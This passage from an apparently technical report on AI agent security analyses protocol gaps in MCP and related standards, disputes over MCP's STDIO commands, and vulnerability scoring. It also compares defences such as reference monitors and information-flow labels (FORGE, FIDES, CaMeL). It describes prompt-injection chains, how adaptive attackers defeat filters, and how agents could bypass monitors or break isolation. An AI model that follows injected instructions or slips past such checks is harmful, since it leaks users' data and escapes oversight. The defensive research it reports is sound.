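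The researchers applied eleven security checks to each protocol, 55 combinations in all. They found 35 gaps in the specifications, and tests on real software confirmed 12 of them. Ten combinations passed, and ten did not apply or were outside the study's scope. Only some of the gaps break a protocol's own rules. For example, A2A sets no limit on how far an agent may pass on a permission it has received, so software that lets the permission grow as it is passed on does not break A2A's rules.

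A clearer violation concerned MCP, whose specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the SDK passed on five test injections unchanged. Probably no server could fully meet this requirement, because a model can't keep instructions and data apart and classifiers miss well-written injections.

The 30 further failures in combinations of protocols show how responsibility becomes hard to trace. In one, text from an MCP tool causes a program that coordinates agents through A2A to give another agent too much authority. Neither protocol's logging covers the coordinating program, so no complete record of the change exists. ANP verifies which agent sent a message, but an agent with a verified identity can still pass on a stranger's instructions.

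To find out who should have prevented these failures, the researchers compiled 35 records of security controls in four of the protocols and identified 32 gaps. In 18, the specification made somebody responsible but the SDK offered no mechanism to enforce the control. Beyond basic message handling, only ANP's identity check had both an owner and enforcement. No protocol assigned anyone to enforce controls on interactions between protocols.

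Most of the combinations exist only as models, because the researchers had no production software for joining the protocols, but anyone can check whether a specification names a responsible party. Someone who finds a flaw in one SDK can report it to the maintainers, but no one owns the combinations, so it is not obvious who should receive a report of a flaw in one. SCAN-MCP's researchers could at least report each chain to the maker of a single server.

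The study tested MCP software from before the protocol's largest revision, which came out on 28 July 2026. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which says the revision strengthens authentication and removes some older risks but gives developers more to secure. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, likewise writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This makes responsibility clearer in one respect, but more people now have to get the same control right.

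### The dispute over MCP's STDIO connection

MCP servers can run remotely or on the user's own computer. The AI application usually starts a local server as a program and exchanges text with it through standard input and output (STDIO). The application's configuration contains the command that starts the server, and MCP's official SDKs execute that command as given.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Many products let people add servers through a web page or a settings file. A stranger who can change the command can run any program on the machine. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text could change the configuration and run a command without any action by the user. OX Security also says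 that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were vulnerable, but only if the user took some action.

OX Security asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the SDKs, for example by having them execute only commands from a fixed list or only those declared in a manifest. A single change would have protected every product built on the SDKs. By OX Security's account, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected and a secure default, and said developers were responsible for sanitising what they put into the configuration. Anthropic was no longer the protocol's only steward by then, as it had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

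Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues that a local server can already run code because somebody chose to start it, and that the application that started it already controls it. The SDK therefore protects neither from the other, and the policy states that STDIO "is not a sandbox". This is a good answer to the complaint that a malicious server can do harm. It answers OX Security less directly, because the attacker in OX Security's cases was an outsider who had managed to write the command, rather than the server or the application.

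The security company ARMO defended the design by comparing it to other developer tools. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has read start-up commands from configuration files since about 2015, and nobody has called that a critical vulnerability. Some code editors run a command from a project's container settings as soon as a user opens the folder, whereas MCP at least requires approval for each server. The comparison works for a file on the user's own computer, but less well for a public web page that accepts a command from any visitor. OX Security attacked several of the products through such pages.

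The two sides largely agree about what the software does. In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the SDK assumes

$$A:\ \text{the command comes from someone entitled to run programs on this machine},$$

and some products do not guarantee this. The repair could go on either side of the link. OX Security has the better practical argument, because one upstream change reaches everybody. Of the ten products in its table, it marked three as patched and six only as reported, while one had a warning. Anthropic and ARMO have the better technical argument, because a function for starting programs has to start programs, and only the product can tell who supplied the command.

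OX Security's own evidence also weakens its proposal for a fixed list of permitted commands in the SDK. The agent toolkit Upsonic already had such a list, but it included npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and the researchers used npx's arguments to run what they wanted. A list in the SDK would have had the same problem if it included launchers like npx, and many MCP servers need one to start.

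Since then, downstream developers have continued to repair their products one at a time. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, including software by Amazon Web Services. By late November, five publicly disclosed flaws had fixes, but many that the researchers had disclosed privately did not.

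### How the CVE system assigns a flaw to a product

The usual way to make a flaw somebody's responsibility is to give it a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that lets vendors, customers and scanning software refer to the same flaw by the same name. Several hundred organisations can assign CVE numbers, generally for their own products. Microsoft assigns them for Copilot, and GitHub assigns them for projects that publish security advisories there, including MCP's SDKs.

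The catalogue assigns each number to a flaw in particular products. Under its rules, a flaw in a protocol gets one number if nobody can use the protocol safely. If a safe way exists, each vulnerable product gets its own number. The STDIO dispute therefore affects which software gets the numbers. Calling the behaviour intended implies that a safe way exists, and the numbers in OX Security's table accordingly belong to LiteLLM, Windsurf and other products, not to MCP. A company that scans its software for known flaws will find an outdated copy of LiteLLM, but the scan will not detect the same mistake in code its own programmers write.

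The CVE system handled EchoLeak more easily because Microsoft made nearly all the parts. One number, CVE-2025-32711, covers the whole chain, including a classifier, a link filter and a Teams service. Vendors once rarely assigned numbers to flaws in online services because customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would do so for critical ones. A chain like those of Zhao and colleagues is much harder to enter in the system. Its web tool, file tool and email tool each work as documented, so no product is clearly defective.

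### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds its own analysis to CVE entries, scored it at 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from answers to eight questions, and they disagreed on two of the answers. They agreed that an attacker could work remotely, without an account, special conditions or any action by the user, although an employee did have to ask Copilot something. They also agreed that the possible loss of secrecy was high and that the attack did not make the service unavailable.

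| Question | Microsoft | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attack affect parts beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority? | Yes | No |
| Can the attacker alter data? | To a limited extent | No |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Changing only the answer about other parts would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the answer about altering data would raise it to 8.2. Changing both would raise it to 9.3.

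Neither score comes with a written explanation, but the larger disagreement appears to be over whether Copilot, the mailbox and the company's files are one system. If they are, the damage stayed inside that system, but if they are separate components with their own permissions, a flaw in Copilot exposed data that belonged to the others. Other analysts also had difficulty deciding where to draw these boundaries, and version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, replaced the question with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and other systems affected through it.

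A company should not use either number to decide how urgently to act. The base score leaves out how likely an attack is, what data the company has, and who can make the repair. For EchoLeak, only Microsoft could make the repair.

### What the weakness catalogue covers

A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies kinds of mistakes instead of individual flaws. Two of its entries describe failures that recur between components.

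CWE-441, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", is also called "Confused Deputy". It covers a product that receives a request and passes it on without preserving the original requester's identity, so the product appears to be the source. Hardy's compiler fits this description because the operating system received the request from the compiler, not the customer. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of the same problem in MCP servers that act as proxies for other services.

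CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", covers two products that handle the same input differently, so that one acts on a false assumption about what the other will do. HTTP request smuggling is a separate entry under it. Copilot's link filter and chat page had this kind of conflict, and the new version of MCP could allow another. According to SC Media, an attacker may be able to bypass security controls when an MCP request's headers do not match its body. A gateway that checks only the headers would then approve something other than what the server carries out.

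These entries help investigators recognise a pattern and search for other cases, but they don't establish who should repair the fault. An interpretation conflict has two sides, and its entry doesn't specify which one is correct. Another entry in the catalogue, CWE-1427, covers products that fail to neutralise outside text before adding it to a model's prompt. Its wording places the duty on whoever builds the prompt, much as MCP's specification places it on whoever runs the server.

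A well-understood weakness can still need many separate repairs. Server-side request forgery, which the catalogue lists as a kind of confused deputy, lets an attacker make a server fetch an address that the attacker could not reach directly. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account of finding this weakness in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city, each of which had to fix its own server.

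## Choosing a repair and testing it

The invented kitchen shop can prevent another wrong refund by removing the false returns policy from its document index or by changing the nightly job that pays whatever the model's summary contains. A broader change could also cover faults the shop hasn't found yet, but it would usually take more work and block more of what the shop wants to do.

### Six repairs for the help desk

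| Repair | At the help desk | Stops | Costs | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one link | The refund job checks the warehouse's record of returned goods | Refunds for goods that nobody sent back | Extra rules for lost parcels and similar cases | Private details in emails |
| Remove an authority | The job prepares refunds and a member of staff pays them | All automatic payments | Staff time and slower refunds | Staff who rely on the model's summary |
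| Separate a shared store | Copied tickets leave the document index | One customer's text reaching another's reply | The model loses past solutions | Lies in a customer's own ticket |
| Pass on the approved object | The job pays a fixed record that a check has approved | Changes and misreadings after the check | Rewriting two programs around one format | False records that pass the check |
| Add a reference monitor | One program checks every refund and email | Any protected action that the rules forbid | Writing and maintaining the rules | Gaps in the rules |
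| Track information flow | Labels follow each text through the system | Forbidden flows through any chain of components | Many blocked legitimate tasks | False data and wrong labels |

Checking the warehouse record is the quickest repair, and it doesn't depend on the model. Even a persuasive ticket can't change whether the kettle is in the warehouse. Removing the job's permission to pay is more certain still, because no ticket can make a program use a permission it doesn't have. But whoever makes the payments instead also needs to see the warehouse record.

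Removing copied tickets from the index repairs two faults, because the copies carried both the false policy and other customers' home addresses. Staff could rewrite the useful solutions as articles so that the model doesn't lose them. The shop could also stop using the summary store for payments. If the refund job took its requests from a queue that only the returns desk can write to, no customer's text would reach it.

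The fourth repair matters if the shop checks each summary in the evening and the job reads it again at night. The model may have rewritten the summary in between, or the two programs may extract different amounts from the same sentence. To avoid both problems, the shop can convert the summary once into a record with an order number, an amount and a card, check that record, and give the job only the record. With Continue's parser, by contrast, Bash interprets the original command again after the check.

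### A reference monitor on every protected action

A *reference monitor* is a mechanism outside the model that allows or refuses every protected action according to a policy. Unlike a patch to the refund job, it also covers programs that somebody adds later, provided that they have no other way to pay or send. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE, which works as follows:

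1. It records each message, tool call and tool result, and links it to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.
2. When an agent attempts a protected action, FORGE holds the action back.
3. It collects the relevant facts, such as the action's arguments, the user's identity and the linked events.
4. It applies the rules. A rule that refuses the action outranks any rule that allows it, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else.

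The shop could write its returns check as a rule of this kind:

$$\mathrm{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \mathrm{Refund}(a) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Returned}(\mathrm{order}(a)).$$

One rule denies a refund if the warehouse has no record of the returned order. Another could add up a customer's refunds over a month, which would close the gap in the shop's limit of £200 per ticket.

Palumbo and colleagues first tried a prompt that told GPT-4.1-mini not to send out secret data. A document with hidden instructions got the model to send the data anyway in all five trials, but the attack never succeeded when FORGE enforced the policy. They also tested a group of agents that need a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none and still answered every question correctly. The average run took 67 seconds with FORGE,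 up from 59, because refused agents had to get approval and retry.

In a test of airline customer service, enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one of the three models did slightly worse. Refusals probably gave agents a chance to correct mistakes, such as trying to cancel a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation.

FORGE depends on every protected action passing through it and on the recorded facts and links being correct. An agent that can open its own network connection may bypass FORGE. Even when both conditions hold, FORGE enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. A language model can translate a plain-language policy into rules, but nothing guarantees that the translation is right.

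Adding rules can also introduce mistakes. *Tether* uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that adding a permissive rule to its monitor cannot override an existing refusal. The shop's sales team could therefore add a rule for a holiday promotion without accidentally lifting the ban on refunds for unreturned goods.

### Labels that follow the data

The shop can check the warehouse record to see whether a kettle came back, but no record shows whether an email contains another customer's private details. To prevent such a leak, the shop can use *information-flow control* to track where the text came from. This technique attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs use the data, and blocks flows that the policy forbids.

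Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One part, $t$, is either trusted or untrusted. The other, $R$, is the set of people who may read the data. An output made from two inputs carries their combined label,

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (\min(t_1, t_2),\ R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where untrusted counts as lower than trusted. The output is trusted only if both inputs are, and a person may read it only if they may read both inputs.

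Suppose a customer, Ana, writes to the help desk about her kettle, and the model finds a copy of an old ticket from Ben. Under the shop's policies, a refund requires a trusted label, and an email may go only to someone in the set of readers.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the developers' instructions | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
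| It reads a staff article | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| It reads Ana's ticket | Untrusted; Ana and staff | Untrusted; Ana and staff |
| It reads the copy of Ben's ticket | Untrusted; Ben and staff | Untrusted; staff |
| It tries to email Ana | Untrusted; staff | Refused, because Ana is not a permitted reader |
| It tries to record a refund | Untrusted; staff | Refused, because the label is untrusted |

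Refusing the email prevents the model from sending Ben's address to Ana. But the software would also refuse a reply that mentions only Ana's kettle, because it can't tell which inputs the model used. The refund rule is worse for the shop because it blocks every refund, as the low-water mark policy would.

If the agent keeps its memory, it starts the next customer's ticket with the label "untrusted; staff" and can't send that customer anything either. When labels spread like this until they restrict almost everything, it is called *label creep*. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied it in simulated groups of agents, without a language model. Each agent took on and kept the strictest label it had handled.

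Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because a message that passed through a coordinator restricted the coordinator too. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, but it adds links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread further. Gregory and colleagues found that none of these designs could prevent label creep, even when every message took the most direct route, so a usable system also needs authorised exceptions.

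*Endorsement* is an exception that treats untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, and *declassification* is one that releases private data. The attacker must not be able to influence the decision to grant either exception. At the help desk, ordinary code could endorse a refund if the warehouse has the order and the amount is no more than the customer paid.

People can grant exceptions too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten things to do. A user can endorse the email once or approve each of the ten actions separately. Endorsement saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious item approves that as well. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation, so users still approve those actions one at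 a time.

### How FIDES works

Another way to limit label creep is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the *Dual LLM pattern*. One model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, and a second, *quarantined* model reads the text but can't call tools. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, combines this pattern with labels:

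1. A tool returns data with a label on each field, such as the subject and body of an email.
2. If a field's label is stricter than that of the planning model's conversation, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES inserts the contents, with their label, when it makes the call.
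4. To learn something about the contents, the planning model can put a question to the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a certain form, such as yes or no.
5. The planning model can also open a variable, but its conversation then takes on the variable's label.
6. Before every tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The planning model fetches the emails as a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends the second variable to the colleague. Nothing in the emails can change who receives the message. An email can still make the summary wrong, for instance if it contains an instruction to leave the summary empty and the quarantined model follows it.

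Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
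| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped the attacks, and the variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked. A stronger model helped further, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were by design, since several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it.

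The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company can't label fields this way because it doesn't know which ones future attacks will use. FIDES also doesn't stop someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls from inferring something about the private data that influenced them.

### How CaMeL works

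CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that contains the whole plan.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Tool results go into the program's variables, and the planning model never sees them.
3. Where the program needs information from a text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
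4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. At the help desk, the program might extract an order number from the ticket, look up the order, refund it if the warehouse has the goods, and send a reply. A ticket couldn't add a step to this program, but it could supply somebody else's order number, so the policy checks have to prevent that.

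Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on those checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. They also found two ways for private data to escape CaMeL's tracking, one inside the tracked program and one in the ordinary code that restarts it after a refusal. Unlike FIDES, CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is sound.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it plans one step at a time and can read a variable's contents if the task requires it. Neither works well when the untrusted text specifies the steps, as in "do what this email asks".

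### What improved in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, questioned the usual comparison with undefended agents. A careful company makes an undefended agent ask a person before every important action, but benchmarks don't measure those interruptions. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the undefended agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anybody, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for the researchers' own system, Prudentia.

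Prudentia modifies FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 37. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers assumed that people would reject every harmful request, but people who see many requests may approve them without reading them.

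Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare FIDES's policy with more specific rules. Their rules check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether its target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from an acceptable source. An agent that has read untrusted text can still take actions that pass both checks. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. Repeating the request is itself a simple defence.

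| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules for each action and its target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The specific rules gave almost the same security as the label policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. The comparison doesn't fairly test FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues apparently applied its policy to an ordinary agent without the hidden variables. Someone also has to write the specific rules for each kind of action, whereas a label policy can cover many tools at once.

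*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lists the permitted ways to continue after a refusal. An authorised person or program can approve one exact call, which leaves the labels unchanged and gives no permission for later calls. The agent can also open a temporary branch of its conversation, read the untrusted text there, and return only a value from a fixed list. The main conversation then keeps its label, though the returned value may be false.

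APPA also checks the label that a call *would* produce. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step would pass, because the agent has read nothing confidential before the call. In 1,320 test runs with APPA, no attack succeeded, and agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. This result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for the same attacks, and is weak evidence about different ones.

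*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a model's output, so that the output carries only their labels. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels. In 3.9% of episodes it missed an influence it should have kept, so it loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, including in code that a model writes while the agent runs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

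*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for everything that might appear. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. An attacker still couldn't add steps but could influence which branch the program took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

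### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. To support this, the paper examines eleven attacks on real products and identifies which of five established security principles each one violated. The attacks include SpAIware, the Claude Code leak through ping, a 2024 attack on Microsoft Copilot that predates EchoLeak, two attacks on the coding agent Devin, and one in which a web page led an agent to paste a harmful command into a terminal.

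| Principle | Requirement | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions it needs | 6 or 7 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the parts that enforce the policy | 2 or 3 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 or 4 |
| Secure information flow | Data doesn't reach places that the policy forbids | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users and developers | 2 |

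Three of the counts are ranges because the paper's summary and case descriptions differ on SpAIware and an attack on the code editor Cursor.

All eleven attacks involved a forbidden flow of information, which supports tracking such flows. But the sample isn't random. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, a blog about attacks on AI products, which is also one of the authors' affiliations. Leaks make good demonstrations, so they may be more common on such a blog than among real attacks. The authors also didn't build the defences they recommend. For the Copilot attack, they acknowledge that their proposals would give incomplete protection, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

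One open problem is separating instructions from data. Agents often need to follow instructions that they find while working, such as the manual for a new tool, so a complete ban on following them would make agents much less useful. Another open problem is turning a plain-language policy into rules and verifying that the rules match the policy.

The third is tracking how information moves through a model. Researchers could measure how much of each input an output contains, remove inputs and observe what changes, or study the model's internals. Developers also have to decide how much text each label should cover, since one label for a whole conversation is too coarse and single tokens are too small to have separate sources.

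### Would better models or more filters be enough?

Monitors and labels take work to build and block legitimate tasks, so a company may prefer to wait for models that resist attacks by themselves. Models have improved, and two that Zhao and colleagues tested leaked nothing. A monitor is also less disruptive when the model is more resistant, because the model attempts fewer forbidden actions.

But resistance to hidden instructions wouldn't solve the shop's problem, because a customer's lie about a promised refund contains no instruction. Even the best possible model couldn't tell from the ticket alone whether the promise was real, but a simple program with access to the warehouse record could check whether the kettle came back.

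The case for filters rests on a calculation. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the proportion that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Without that assumption, the calculation is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2),$$

where $M_i$ means that filter $i$ misses the attack. Filters often learn from similar examples, so an attack that one misses is more likely to get past the others. If the second filter misses 60% of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what remains, the result is 4.8%, almost fifty times as high.

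Even the corrected figure of 10% doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because it describes a fixed collection of attacks. A real attacker can send a message, see whether it works, and rewrite it. The attacker needs only one message that passes all three filters, and can then reuse it until somebody changes a filter. Even if the filters were independent and the attacker learned nothing from failures, about 3,000 different attempts, which a program can easily generate, would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

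In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's methods, which included automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Of four filters for prompt injection, three let through over 90% of the automated attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Combining filters didn't stop the attacks either.

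These attackers had large computing budgets, and their automated search had access to each filter's confidence score. An outsider attacking a company's product would usually have less information, so the 90% figure is not a forecast for a typical product. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defense because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. The shop could use one to reduce the number of malicious tickets, as long as payments don't depend on the filter.

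Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any containment. In the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a shared package service did undo the isolation between agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that containment should therefore include shared services, and concedes that this is hard to build. Its better argument is that people can read explicit rules, check them for gaps, and tighten them without reopening gaps they had already closed. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't ensure that it will still resist the others.

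### Testing the repair

Suppose the shop removes copied tickets from the index and installs a monitor that checks every refund and email. It should first rerun the whole chain in an isolated copy of the system, from the saved June ticket to a test bank account. It needs at least 59 runs without a failure, according to the rerun formula, and more to detect a failure that the repair has made rarer but not eliminated.

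The monitor doesn't need that many repetitions, because its rules give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. A tester can leave out the model and send refund requests directly to the monitor, varying the order number, the amount and the customer. Switching off one defence at a time also helps. When FIDES ran without its label checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself.

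Next, the shop should vary the attack. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called Spotlighting, which marks certain parts of the model's input so that the model can tell them apart from the rest. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. The shop's testers should have full details of the repair and try to defeat it. They can reword the ticket, split the false policy across several tickets, or put it in another field that the model reads, such as a delivery note. People should do some of this testing, because in a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

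The testers should judge each attempt by its effect, using the test bank's records and the outgoing mail. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent tries to make a harmful call, even if the monitor refuses it. When Palumbo and colleagues corrected for this, the success rate against their specific rules fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The shop also needs to run ordinary tickets, including genuine refunds, because a monitor that refuses everything would pass every attack test.

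If an attacker may have copied a password or token, the shop has to replace it and then try the old one on every service that accepted it, to confirm that each now refuses it. Cline's staff skipped this test.

The shop should repeat these tests whenever a component changes, including the model, a tool, a rule or a program that reads a shared store. Some changes come from outside, as when GitHub sped up its cache clean-up and made Cline's release process easier to attack. Saved attacks make the repeat tests quick, but they gradually become a fixed collection like the one Spotlighting passed, so the testers also have to write new attacks.
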